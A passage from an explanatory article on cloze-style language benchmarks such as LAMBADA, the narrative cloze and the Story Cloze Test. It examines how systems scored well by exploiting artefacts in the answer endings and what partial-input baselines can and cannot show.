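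Chu and colleagues labelled 100 items by the minimum understanding each required. Nine required only picking the one name in the passage, and 19 required only tracking who was speaking. The Gated Attention Reader got 89% of the first group and 84% of the second right. It got 38% of the 21 that required working out what a pronoun or similar expression referred to, and 21% of the 24 that required outside knowledge, such as that explosions make noise. On unfiltered passages, it predicted the last word correctly 9.3% of the time, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary LSTM, because it can only copy words from the passage and most of those passages don't contain the answer.

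For the next two years, the highest scores came from systems that chose from the passage. *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension* (2018) describes one that learned to track the characters and reached 59.23%. Scores depended heavily on whether the system chose from the passage. *Universal Transformers* (2018) tested the same network design both ways. The design got about 19% as an ordinary language model and 56.25% when choosing from the passage, a result that *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) cites.

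### Large language models

GPT-2 ended the advantage of systems that could only copy words from the passage. It could answer with any word and got 52.66% right without training on LAMBADA. Most of its mistakes were words that could come next but could not end the sentence. For instance, a model that continues "he put down the" with "heavy" may still be following the story, but it hasn't been told to finish the sentence in one word. When OpenAI's researchers blocked very common words, which often lead on to further text, the score rose to 63.24%. Restricting GPT-2 to words from the passage lowered its score, because 19% of the answers weren't there. GPT-2 may still have copied from the passage, but it no longer needed to be restricted to those words to find the right one.

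GPT-3 had the same difficulty with where to stop. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports 76.2% accuracy when the model continued the passage. The score rose to 86.4% when the researchers rewrote each item as a sentence with a blank at the end and first showed the model several solved examples. The smallest model in the family lost almost 20 points in the same format, apparently because it could not pick up the pattern.

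Whether 86.4% equals human performance depends on which estimate one uses. Chu and colleagues had one person attempt 100 items, and that person got 86. With so few items, the margin of error is about seven points either way, and the score describes only one reader. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) puts human accuracy above 95%. The way the dataset was built can't show which estimate is right, because items were included only if two people had solved them.

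Even comparisons between models need care. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) tested a model called T0 with GPT-3's blank format. It got 27.8% on the official dataset and 40.5% on the variant that OpenAI had used. The choice of file changed the score by nearly 13 points, more than many of the improvements that papers had reported on this test.

A test on which a model from 2020 matched a human reader is unlikely to separate the strongest systems of 2026, but researchers still use LAMBADA as a quick check on small models and on training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) includes it among ten core benchmarks. The developers of *Gaperon* (2025), a French and English model, noticed early in training that their model trailed others on LAMBADA, and suspected that some rivals had trained on the book collection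 LAMBADA came from.

A study from October 2026 gives an idea of LAMBADA's current standing. In *Voltic*, Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray compared new designs for a model's memory, using networks of about 45 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Their main average covers eight tests of "reasoning and comprehension". They add LAMBADA separately as a ninth test, which they describe as final-word prediction. One of their designs came first on the eight tests, but a rival was within 0.01 points of it when LAMBADA was included.

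### What surviving the filter shows

LAMBADA's filter provides direct evidence about each item, which the Children's Book Test never had. Two people guessed the exact word from the full passage, and ten failed to guess it from the last sentence alone. But other readers might still be able to guess a word that these ten missed. If a quarter of all readers could guess a word from the last sentence, ten in a row would still miss it about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). If a tenth could, ten in a row would miss it about 35% of the time. With thousands of items, some such words will have passed the filter.

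The two successful readers also guessed correctly by luck at times, which is presumably why Chu's reader missed 14 of the 100 items. That reader solved 79 of the 87 items whose answer was in the passage, but only 7 of the 13 whose answer was not. The second group is very small, but the difference suggests that people agree less when the answer is not in the passage.

The filter also compared only two conditions, the whole passage and the last sentence alone. An item could pass if the last two sentences were enough, so passing doesn't show that a solver needs the opening of the passage, which is only about 75 tokens away. LAMBADA can therefore show that a model uses text beyond the last sentence, but not that it keeps a long story consistent.

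Models can also do better than people with limited context. On the Children's Book Test, the LSTM restored 81.3% of verbs from a single sentence, compared with 71.6% for people. A model might likewise guess some of LAMBADA's missing words from the last sentence alone, even though ten people could not, or it might have memorised the novel. Running each model on only the last sentence would show how often it can answer without the rest of the passage. Even when a model does need the passage, it may answer by repeating a prominent name or noticing whose turn it is to speak.

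The selection also left few verbs among the answers (7.7%), partly because readers could often guess common ones such as "ask" and "call" from the sentence alone. Paperno and colleagues suspected that people also find it harder to predict a word from a sequence of events than from earlier mentions of the same person or thing. As a result, LAMBADA mostly tests whether a model can work out who or what a sentence is about, and rarely whether it can predict what happens next.

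## Missing events: the narrative cloze

Before LAMBADA appeared, Chambers and Jurafsky had already proposed a test with missing events, the "narrative cloze", in their 2008 paper *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*. They wanted to know whether a program had learned scripts, meaning knowledge of what usually happens in a familiar situation and in what order.

*Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced scripts as a way for programs to understand accounts of everyday situations. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* sketched one for a restaurant from the customer's point of view. The customer goes in, sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats, asks for the bill, tips the waitress, pays the cashier and leaves. Someone who reads that John went into a restaurant, ordered a hamburger and found it tasteless can use this script to infer that he sat down and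 ate some of it. The script also explains why the next sentence can mention "the waitress" without introducing her.

Researchers wrote the early scripts by hand, one situation at a time. Chambers and Jurafsky wanted a program to learn them from newspapers.

### Turning a story into a chain

The program follows one person, the protagonist, through a text and records each verb that involves them, along with their grammatical role. For example, a football player called McCann throws two interceptions, Toledo pulls him aside and tells him he'll start, and McCann completes his first two passes. This becomes a narrative chain of five events: (threw, subject), (pulled, object), (told, object), (start, subject), (completed, subject). The tester removes one event, and the program ranks all candidate events by how well they fit the other four. The chain leaves out much of the story, including the fact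 that McCann's throws were intercepted.

The ranking uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two events share a protagonist than they would by chance:

pmi(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a) is the share of events in the training texts that are a, and P(a, b) is the share of event pairs with a common protagonist that are a and b. If two events are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A candidate's score is the sum of its PMI with each known event.

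Suppose the program has to supply what happens after Omar loses his hat and leans out of the boat. Its training texts contain a million events and a million pairs (all the numbers here are invented). "Lose" occurs 2,000 times, "lean" 1,000 times and "fall" 5,000 times, always with the protagonist as subject, and "lean" and "fall" form a pair 50 times. Then

pmi(lean, fall) = ln [ 0.00005 / (0.001 × 0.005) ] = ln 10 ≈ 2.30

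| Candidate | Occurrences | Pairs with "lose" | Pairs with "lean" | PMI with "lose" | PMI with "lean" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fall | 5,000 | 40 | 50 | 1.39 | 2.30 | 3.69 |
| say | 100,000 | 160 | 60 | −0.22 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| yodel | 20 | 1 | 1 | 3.22 | 3.91 | 7.13 |

"Say" forms more pairs with the known events than "fall" does, but its score is negative because an event so common would form even more by chance. "Yodel" has the highest score because of two coincidences. PMI is unreliable for rare events in this way, so Chambers and Jurafsky reduced the scores of such events to limit the error.

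### Average rank and recall at N

Chambers and Jurafsky scored their program by average rank, the missing event's average position in the list of guesses. They trained it on about a million news articles and extracted 740 test events by hand from 69 others. When it ignored grammatical roles, the program ranked the missing verb 1,160th on average out of about 9,000 candidates. A version that counted any two verbs in the same article as a pair, whether or not they shared a participant, averaged 1,826th. A random order would average about 4,500th.

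Following a protagonist therefore helped, though 1,160th is still far down the list. Chambers and Jurafsky did not claim that the task was "solvable even by humans", and offered it only as a way to compare systems. It is hard to see which script would help anyone fill a gap in one of their test chains, which came from a newspaper editorial and consisted of the verbs "occupied", "brought", "rejected", "projected", "met" and "appeared", with President Bush as the subject.

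A few very bad guesses can dominate an average rank. If the missing events in five tests come 1st, 4th, 9th, 40th and 4,946th, the average is 1,000. In *Skip N-grams and Ranking Functions for Predicting Script Events* (2012), Jans, Bethard and colleagues proposed recall at N, the share of tests in which the missing event is among the first N guesses. In the same five tests, recall at 10 is 60% and recall at 50 is 80%. Which method does better can depend on the score used. On a collection of fairy tales, PMI had a better average rank than a rival method (1,455 against 1,650), but the rival had better recall at 50 (33.8% against 19.8%).

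The rival method used bigram probabilities, a standard tool of language modelling. For a gap at the end of a chain, it scores a candidate by multiplying the probabilities that it follows each known event. If all the pairs in Omar's example occurred in that order, "say" follows "lose" 160 times in 2,000 and "lean" 60 times in 1,000, so its score is 0.08 × 0.06 = 0.0048. "Fall" scores 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. This method doesn't correct for how common an event is, and on Reuters news stories it raised recall at 50 from 19.5% to 51.8%.

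### What guessing "said" earned

Pichotta and Mooney (2014), in *Statistical Script Learning with Multi-Argument Events*, tried a baseline that ignored the story. It ranked events by how often they occurred in the training texts, so it produced the same list for every gap. The missing event was among the first ten on that list in 29.7% of 10,000 tests, a measure called recall at 10. The method of Jans and colleagues scored 28.2%, and Pichotta and Mooney's own system, which kept track of how several people interacted, scored 33.6%.

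*Script Induction as Language Modeling* (Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues, 2015) then applied a general-purpose language model to the task, treating each event as a word and predicting it from up to four events before it.

| Method | Average rank | Recall at 10 | Recall at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency alone | 400 | 29.5% | 48.0% |
| PMI | 1,115 | 11.6% | 28.6% |
| Bigram probabilities | 868 | 29.8% | 48.3% |
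| Language model | 292 | 36.6% | 56.8% |

Rudinger and colleagues concluded that either language models learn scripts better than the earlier methods, or the narrative cloze is a poor test of script knowledge, but they didn't say which. The first row of the table strongly supports the second explanation, because a method with no knowledge of scripts got most of the way to the best score. The language model did gain about seven points of recall at 10 from context, but almost a third of the tests came from chains of only two events, which left a single event as context.

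Chambers (2017), in *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test*, traced the problem to changes that other researchers had made to the test since 2008. They replaced hand-extracted chains with automatic ones, which contained parsing errors. They tested every chain in an article instead of only the main character's, and gave systems the position of the missing event in the text. They also kept repeated events, and forms of "said" made up 20% of the data. In one chain of ten events, five were "X said", so always guessing "said" would be right half the time. The original rules would have counted "said" once among six different events, so the same guess would have scored 17%.

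The bias towards common events also explains much of PMI's low score. When Chambers ran PMI on an automatic test, its recall at 50 was 3.8%, but it rose to 39.1% after he excluded rare events from its guesses. Frequency alone scored 33.8% and bigrams 46.5%. For one chain about a player who scored, set up and headed, the most frequent events were "said", "have" and "had", while PMI's first guesses were "scored", "beat" and "played", which look much more like knowledge of football. But Chambers did not rerun the systems on hand-made chains, so his results don't show which would do best on the test as first designed.

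### Five candidates instead of thousands

Granroth-Wilding and Clark (2016), in *What Happens Next?*, turned the narrative cloze into a multiple-choice test. The system receives a chain of events and chooses the next one from five candidates, the real event and four drawn at random from other articles, with the names changed to match the chain. They also removed the ten most common kinds of event. Since the distractors come from the same collection as the answers, common events appear among both, and always choosing the most common candidate should score little better than chance (20%).

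Events in this version keep their objects, because the verb alone doesn't show whether someone performed a play or surgery, or went on holiday or to church. In one item, a man called Giardino dies, attends a reunion, joins a board, leads an effort, improves an operation and proposes a cut. These events follow the order of the text, which is apparently an obituary. The candidates for the missing event are that he received a response, drove a mile, seemed, discovered the truth or modernised a procedure.

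Most readers would probably choose the last, but they could do so just by noticing that it is also about business. Granroth-Wilding and Clark's results suggest that topic similarity does help. They tried word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Vectors learned from ordinary news text, with no training on event chains, got 29.0% right, close to PMI's 30.5%. Vectors learned from the chains reached 42.2%, and a neural network trained to judge whether two events belong to the same chain reached 49.6%. The network must have learned something about which events go together, but with random distractors it is hard to separate knowledge of scripts from knowledge of topics.

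Chambers recommended returning to tests built by hand, so that people could select events central to a situation and leave out reporting verbs such as "said". One replacement he suggested was the Story Cloze Test, a set of human-written stories he had helped create. Pichotta and Mooney had noticed a more basic problem that hand selection cannot fix. Writers seldom state what readers can easily infer, so a story about a restaurant may never mention that the customer ate. A test made by removing events from a text can only cover events the writer mentioned.

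### Missing events in historical lives

Language models can now write the missing event as a sentence instead of ranking verbs. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, used this form of the cloze to test whether models could suggest plausible events for gaps in the historical record. They used an archive of Black writing, including much that has not circulated widely. To limit contamination, they searched the public training data of one model family, OLMo-2, and discarded archive documents with many matching sentences. They then chose 156 people whose names were rare in both the archive and the training data.

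OpenAI's o3 model compiled a timeline of each person's life from the documents, with one sentence per event and a median of six events. Three experts checked 30 timelines and judged 98.3% of the events correct, though only two-thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

In the main test, a model received a timeline with one event missing, along with that event's date, and wrote a sentence to fill the gap. A separate program measured how similar the sentence's story content was to that of the original. Answers scoring above a fixed threshold counted as correct. Sui and colleagues set the threshold to match the judgements of a history student, who had marked whether each generated event captured the gist of the real one.

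With basic instructions, scores ranged from 24.7% for the smallest OLMo-2 model to 51.0% for GPT-5-chat. Telling GPT-5-chat what type of event was missing, such as a job or a relationship, raised its score to 55.5%. It scored highest, at 59.7%, with a further prompt that told it to act as a historian and storyteller.

Such prompts had inconsistent effects. One that urged "bold, creative inference" raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from 38.5% to 58.8%, but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model from 48.4% to 34.3%. The timelines were the same, so a single score is weak evidence of how well a model can reconstruct a person's life. Across all models, accuracy was highest for roles and appointments (44.8%) and lowest for beliefs and opinions (24.9%), which are harder to infer from what someone did.

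Sui and colleagues also varied the size of the gap, but only with the largest OLMo-2 model and as a check on the timelines. When they revealed the opening words of the missing event, the model's answers became steadily more similar to the original. When they removed two events in a row, similarity fell, and it fell further with three. They took this as a sign that neighbouring events depend on each other. The drop may also reflect lost context, since removing three events from a typical timeline leaves only three. They compared each answer only with its own original, so the model could have written three events that contradicted one another without extra penalty.

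Models did worst near the end of a timeline, where accuracy was 33.7%, compared with 45.0% at the beginning. They also did worse on the longest timelines than on the shortest. Sui and colleagues suggest that long contexts remain difficult for models, but later events may be less predictable, and people with long timelines may have had more unusual lives. Researchers would have to test the same gap with and without the distant events to tell these explanations apart.

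## The Story Cloze Test and how it was answered without the story

In the Story Cloze Test, which Chambers had suggested as a replacement for the narrative cloze, a system reads the first four sentences of a five-sentence story and chooses between two endings. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, designed it because systems were improving their narrative cloze scores with shallow methods, such as always guessing "said". The new test used stories about daily life instead of news articles, and people checked every item. But within a year, three teams found that a program could choose the right ending more than 70% of the time without reading the story.

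### How the test was made

The team first needed a large supply of ordinary stories. Personal blogs contain plenty, but bloggers wander off the subject, so Mostafazadeh and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk about 26 cents a story to write new ones. The result was ROCStories, a collection of 49,255 stories by 932 writers. ("ROC" stands for Rochester, the home of the lead author's university.)

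Each story had to have five sentences of at most 70 characters each, with a clear beginning and end and something happening in between. The events had to be realistic, and every detail had to matter. In the instructions, a story in which a kitten beats a puppy at basketball was unacceptable, but the same story about two people called Sam and Bill was acceptable. A story about a girl who cheats in an exam was unacceptable because it mentioned that she lived in an apartment. The acceptable version said instead that she usually got good grades.

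To see how much the sentences depended on each other, the team shuffled 50 randomly chosen stories and asked five people to put each one back in order. They restored the exact order 82% of the time, so most of these stories have a logic that readers can follow. However, people placed the first and last sentences more reliably than the middle ones, which suggests that they also used their sense of how stories open and close.

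To make the test, the team cut the last sentence from 13,500 of the stories and showed the remaining four sentences to other workers. For each opening, one worker wrote both a right and a wrong ending, for 10 cents. Both endings had to include a character from the story and make sense when read alone, so that the wrong one was not meant to stand out as nonsense or as being about a stranger. Having one person write both endings also prevented differences between writers from giving away the answer.

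The team then joined each ending to its opening, which made 27,000 complete stories. Three people rated each story's coherence as −1, 0 or 1. The team kept an item only if all three gave 1 to the version with the right ending and 0 to the version with the wrong one. That left 3,742 items, or 28%, which the team split at random into a validation set and a test set of 1,871 each. Researchers could adjust their systems on the validation set and train them on the rest of ROCStories, which contains no wrong endings.

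In one item, Karen's college roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city. Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate." Both are normal sentences about the story's characters, but the story gives Karen no reason to hate her roommate.

### The first scores

Mostafazadeh and colleagues tried nine systems. The best scored 58.5% and was a neural network trained on ROCStories to represent a story's opening and its ending as similar lists of numbers. Always choosing the first ending scored 51.3%. On a test of this length, random guessing scores within about 2.3 points of 50% in 95% of attempts, and six of the nine systems scored within that range.

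One of the six used a method from the narrative cloze and chose the ending whose events had the highest PMI with the events in the story. It scored 47.8%. Its events leave out places, so it represents going to a homeless shelter and going to the beach as the same event.

The paper gives human accuracy as 100%. This figure results from the team discarding every item on which the three raters disagreed, so it doesn't show that a new reader would never make a mistake.

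With people at 100% and machines barely above chance, the test seemed to require something the machines lacked. Mostafazadeh and colleagues wrote that any model that did well would be "demonstrating some level of deeper story understanding". But low scores for nine systems can't show that every shallow method will fail. These nine also hadn't learned from examples of wrong endings, because the training stories didn't contain any.

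The team had checked whether the endings alone revealed the answer. One of the nine systems ignored the story and chose the ending whose main event got more search-engine results, on the assumption that people write more often about likely events. This ending-only baseline scored just 52.0%, which made the test items look sound.

### Scores from the endings alone

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, tested whether people write differently when they have to write a wrong ending. They trained a simple classifier on the endings in the validation set, each labelled right or wrong, without the stories. It used the length of the ending, short sequences of words and every run of four characters. In the word sequences, they replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with its part of speech, so that these sequences would capture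 grammar more than subject matter. (The runs of characters still carry some meaning, since "hate" is one of them.)

The classifier labelled 64.5% of endings correctly when it judged them one at a time, where guessing would get 50%. It scored 72.4% on the actual test, which required choosing between two endings. Choosing is easier because the classifier only has to find the worse of the two. If its scores for right and wrong endings form two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart, its accuracy is Φ(d/2) on single endings and Φ(d/√2) on pairs. Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. An accuracy of 64.5% on single endings gives d ≈ 0.74, and therefore an expected accuracy of about 70% on pairs. The real score may be higher because the same author wrote both endings in a pair, so the author's habits affect both scores and cancel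 out in the comparison.

Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017), in *Pay Attention to the Ending*, got almost the same result with a neural network. It scored 74.7% with the story, and a simpler version trained on the endings alone scored 72.5%. The difference is 2.2 points, or about 41 of the 1,871 items. They also gave 100 pairs of endings, without the stories, to a native English speaker who knew the task and who chose correctly 78 times. With only one person and 100 pairs, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so people may be no better than the network without the story, or quite a lot better.

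A third team, Mihaylov and Frank, averaged the word vectors in each ending and trained a classifier on the two averages (*Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination*, 2017). The classifier scored 70.7% from the endings alone, and 72.4% when they added the words of the story and measures of how similar each ending was to it. With the similarity measures alone, it scored 58%.

All three teams trained on the validation set instead of ROCStories, so their systems could learn from the wrong endings. *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task* (Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues, 2017), an overview of a competition on the test, reports that retraining the original best system on 98,159 complete stories, about twice as many as before, raised its score by one point, to 59.5%. Training on 1,871 pairs of endings, without any stories, gave a score about 13 points higher.

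### What gave the endings away

Cai and colleagues tried four simple rules for choosing an ending without the story. The first used a sentiment analyser, a program that scores how positive a sentence is, to choose the more positive ending. The second chose the ending with fewer negation words, such as "not" and "never", and the third chose the longer ending. The fourth chose the ending that was more probable under a simple language model trained on the endings in ROCStories.

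Some rules can't decide every item, because both endings may have the same score. If a rule applies to a share s of the items and the rest are guesses, its accuracy a where it applies follows from

overall accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.5

For negation, 0.554 = 0.207a + 0.793 × 0.5, so a is about 0.76.

| Choose the ending that is | Share of items where the rule applies | Accuracy on the whole test | Implied accuracy where it applies |
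|---|---|---|---|
| More positive | 65.9% | 58.7% | 63% |
| Less negated | 20.7% | 55.4% | 76% |
| Longer | 100% | 53.2% | 53% |
| More probable in general | 100% | 54.6% | 55% |

Choosing the happier ending therefore did about as well as the best of the nine systems that Mostafazadeh and colleagues tried. Their own sentiment method instead chose the ending whose mood matched the story's, and it scored 49.2%. In the 2017 competition, three teams reached 60–65% with sentiment alone.

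Right and wrong endings also differed in their most common words. "Great", "found", "new" and the exclamation mark were among the fifty most common words and marks in right endings but not in wrong ones. The corresponding list for wrong endings included "not", "never" and "hated", and "hated" alone is enough to answer the item about Karen. Schwartz and colleagues also found that right endings contained more pronouns and adjectives and more uses of "and", while wrong endings more often began with a name. Right endings were only slightly longer, averaging 8.75 words compared with 8.47 for wrong ones.

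Other items suggest why wrong endings were so negative. In one, Gina can't find her phone, remembers that she was in the car earlier and runs outside with the keys. The wrong ending is that she no longer wanted her phone. In another, Sammy's coffee grinder breaks and he tries to crush the beans with a hammer. The wrong ending is that he wasn't very keen on coffee. The writers needed a sensible sentence about the same character that didn't fit the story. An easy way to write one was to say that the character didn't want the thing the story was about, and many writers probably did this.

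None of these clues is reliable for a single item. In a story about two friends at the beach, one warns the other to watch out for the waves. In the right ending a wave knocks her down, and in the wrong one the ocean is calm, so choosing the happier ending would fail. The four rules also explain only a little of what the neural network had learned. Its scores for endings correlated at 0.21 with sentiment and 0.14 with general probability, so it must have combined many weak clues or used others.

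Some clues depended on knowledge of the world. The person who judged endings for Cai and colleagues could see that "the glasses fixed his headaches immediately" was more likely than an optometrist handing out comfortable sneakers. That choice takes some common sense, which is part of what the test was supposed to measure. But it requires no information from the story, so it can't show that a reader followed it.

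### Whether stories simply end that way

The ending-only systems may have learned something true about stories. If most everyday stories end happily, preferring a happy ending is reasonable and not an accident of how one dataset was made. Mostafazadeh and colleagues left this question open in their overview of the competition.

Schwartz and colleagues provide evidence that the writing task affected how people wrote. They trained another classifier that could tell the right endings from the original endings of ROCStories stories 68.5% of the time. Both kinds of ending are coherent, so they should have been hard to tell apart if the task had made no difference. Length was the strongest clue. Original endings averaged 11 words, and people wrote more and used more exclamation marks when finishing their own story than when finishing someone else's.

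They also noticed that wrong endings resemble deceptive writing, which earlier studies had found to be more negative and to contain fewer pronouns. They suggest that knowingly writing a wrong ending puts people in a different state of mind. That is speculative, and the need to write a sensible sentence that doesn't fit the story may explain much of the difference.

Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018) report contrary evidence in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*. They trained a network on ROCStories, using real endings as the right ones and random sentences from other stories as the wrong ones. The network didn't see the rest of the story, so it could learn only how endings differ from other sentences. It scored 60.8% on the test, again without the stories, although it had never seen a wrong ending written by a person. A network of the same design scored 72.6% after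 training on the validation set.

This suggests that both explanations are partly right. A general sense of how stories end adds about 11 points over guessing, and examples of deliberately wrong endings add about 12 more. Only the second gain is clearly an artefact, a pattern created by how the data was made. But neither gain depends on the particular story, so both weaken the claim that a high score shows story understanding.

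The systems may also have learned the habits of particular writers. One person wrote 1,461 of the original 13,500 pairs, and the validation and test sets are random halves of the pairs that were kept, so both almost certainly contain work by the same people. A system could learn from the validation set how a prolific writer tends to write wrong endings, then apply that to the same writer's items in the test set. Testing on items by different writers would have shown how much of the 72% came from such habits.

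### Why checking each item did not help

The raters, unlike the classifiers, read each story as a whole and decided whether it made sense. They had to confirm that "Karen hated her roommate" was a poor ending to the story about the concert, and they had no reason to object to the word "hated" in a wrong ending. But across thousands of items, "hated" appears more often in wrong endings than in right ones, and nobody can see that by reading one item at a time. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) makes the same point about datasets in general, that people judge examples one by one while a learning program finds whatever recurs across all of them.

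The rule that every ending had to make sense alone didn't prevent this either. Two endings can both make sense while one is much more likely than the other, as with the glasses and the sneakers. The coherence check may even have made the clues stronger. It removed items on which raters disagreed, and raters presumably disagreed more often about a subtle wrong ending than about one that flatly contradicted what the character wanted.

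Better instructions to writers might have helped. Schwartz and colleagues tried their method on COPA, an earlier test of common sense whose makers had told writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang. In one question, the test-taker chooses whether someone put a plate in the sink because they had finished eating or because they had skipped dinner. The classifier scored 53.2%, close to guessing, though it had less to learn from because COPA has only 1,000 questions.

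### How much the story added

If a system can score 72% from the endings alone, then scoring 75% with the story is very little evidence of using it. Cai and colleagues concluded that any meaningful system should have to beat the best ending-only score rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that their system scored almost five points higher when they dropped the first three of the story's four sentences. They represented each sentence as 4,800 numbers from a network trained on thousands of novels to predict the sentences before and after a given one. The system scored 72.6% with the endings alone, 71.6% when it was also given the whole story, and 76.5% when it was given the endings and only the story's fourth sentence.

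They offer two explanations. There may be fewer ways to continue a story as it nears its end, so the last sentence before the ending usually suggests the right one, and earlier details only add uncertainty. Or the workers may have concentrated on the fourth sentence when they wrote the endings. Some test items fit the second explanation. In one, Tom takes Sheryl to a carnival, wins her stuffed bears and gets down on one knee at the Ferris wheel. The two possible endings are that he proposes and that he wipes mud off his boot. A reader can choose between them from the Ferris wheel scene alone.

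However, the comparison doesn't show that the first three sentences contain no useful information. The system that used the whole story had a smaller network than the one that used the fourth sentence, and it had fewer than 2,000 examples from which to learn how to combine four sentences. The team also trained it only once, whereas the other scores are averages of five attempts. It may simply have been bad at using the story, as was the memory network that Kaushik and Lipton tested on the Children's Book Test.

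There is better evidence that the stories did matter. Schwartz and colleagues trained a language model on ROCStories and used it to calculate how much the story raised the probability of each ending:

P(ending | story) / P(ending)

The logarithm of this ratio is the PMI between the story and the ending, so an ending that would be likely after any story has no advantage. Choosing the ending with the higher ratio gave 67.7% accuracy, compared with 55% for choosing the ending with the higher probability given the story. Right endings tend to be likelier in general, so dividing by the ending's probability without the story should remove a clue rather than add one. It is therefore hard to explain 67.7% unless the model used the story. Even so, adding the language model's probabilities to the ending-only classifier raised its score by only 2.8 points, so clues in the story and in the endings must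 often have favored the same answer. The combined system scored 75.2% and won the 2017 competition.

Stronger models gained more accuracy from seeing the story. *BERT*, a language model Google released in 2018, learned to restore masked words from the context on both sides. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019) reports that a system based on it scored 90.1% on the original test with the whole story and 80.6% with the endings alone. The same system without BERT scored 77.8% and 75.9%.

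| System | Endings alone | Whole story | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihaylov and Frank | 70.7% | 72.4% | 1.7 |
| Schwartz and colleagues | 72.4% | 75.2% | 2.8 |
| Cai and colleagues | 72.5% | 74.7% | 2.2 |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | 72.6% | 71.6% | −1.0 |
| 2019 system without BERT | 75.9% | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| 2019 system with BERT | 80.6% | 90.1% | 9.5 |

Giving BERT the story as well as the endings eliminated about half of its errors, compared with 8% for the system of Cai and colleagues. So the tiny differences between scores with and without the story in 2017 partly reflected how poorly the systems of the time read stories. BERT was also better at exploiting the endings, and without the story it scored slightly higher than the one person who had tried the test that way. As in the earlier experiments, the fourth sentence of the story mattered most, and removing it sharply lowered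 every system's score.

### What an ending-only score can prove

Comparing scores with and without the story doesn't show how a system chose its answers when it had the story. The ending-only system is a separate system that had only the endings to learn from. A system with access to the story might rely on the same clues in the endings, or it might use the story even for items it could have answered without it.

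Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied this in natural language inference (NLI), where a system reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, must be false or could be either. Like the endings in the Story Cloze Test, the hypotheses contain clues to the answer. On a large dataset called SNLI, a model given only the hypothesis was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for one also given the premise.

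They chose items that a system could answer by a shortcut and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. In one, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, which makes the hypothesis false, and the new premise puts her in the Sahara, which makes it true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep giving the old answer. Across 600 edited items from two datasets, the model trained on both sentences usually changed its answer correctly. The paper describes its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but the model was right only 42% of the time when the answer changed from "could be either" to "must be true".

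Still, this model used the premise in most cases, even though its training data was full of clues. Srikanth and Rudinger compare the model to a student whose practice questions contain giveaways. The student has to rely on the giveaways if the teacher removes everything else, but may still learn the subject properly from the full questions. They conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, not proof that it is.

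How much models attend to the premise seems to depend on the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the premise with an unrelated one and counted how often a model correctly dropped its original answer. Models did so at least 97% of the time on RTE, a small NLI dataset, but between 47% and 82% of the time on MNLI, where the hypotheses contain stronger clues. On MNLI, GPT-3 did so 93% of the time when given only instructions and 62% when also given nine solved examples, although its accuracy on ordinary items improved.

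However, a high score on partial input didn't always mean that models ignored the rest of the input. In SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, the questions alone contained strong clues, but models almost always changed their answer when given an unrelated passage. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also distinguishes a clue that exists from one that a model uses. To test programs that look for the mistake in an AI agent's work, it moves a clue and leaves the mistake in place, so any change in the answer must come from the clue.

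Choosing the right answer without the context can also involve more than spotting suspicious words. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the answer choices from multiple-choice questions but not the questions themselves. The models did better than always picking the most common answer position in 11 of 12 tests. When asked to infer the missing question, one model sometimes succeeded. In 43 cases where it reached the right answer through a question that made sense, 42% of its questions meant the same as the original. The person who chose the glasses over the sneakers may have done something similar, by imagining a story about a man with headaches who visits an optometrist.

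A more direct way to test whether models rely on clues in the answers is to reuse the same answers for different questions. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched existing tests for pairs of questions that could share the same two answers, with a different answer correct for each. A model that ignores the question can get only half of these right. They tested 12 models on 820 such questions, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original tests. Clues in the answers therefore didn't explain why some models ranked above others, though they may still have raised every model's scores.

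One could do the same for Karen by writing a second opening in which her roommate borrows money for the concert and never pays it back, which makes "Karen hated her roommate" the right ending. A system that avoids the word "hated" would get one version right and the other wrong, so it would score 50% on such pairs.

### Why a low score proves even less

A low score on the endings alone may only reflect a weak system. The search-engine method scored 52%, but trained classifiers later scored 72% on the same endings. The search-engine method failed because it looked for only one clue, the popularity of the main event, and the endings contained others.

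Feng and colleagues showed that even a perfect partial-input system could miss a shortcut. They designed a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The combination of the two gave away the answer:

| | Hypothesis contains B | Hypothesis contains D | Hypothesis contains F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise contains A | True | Either | False |
| Premise contains C | False | True | Either |
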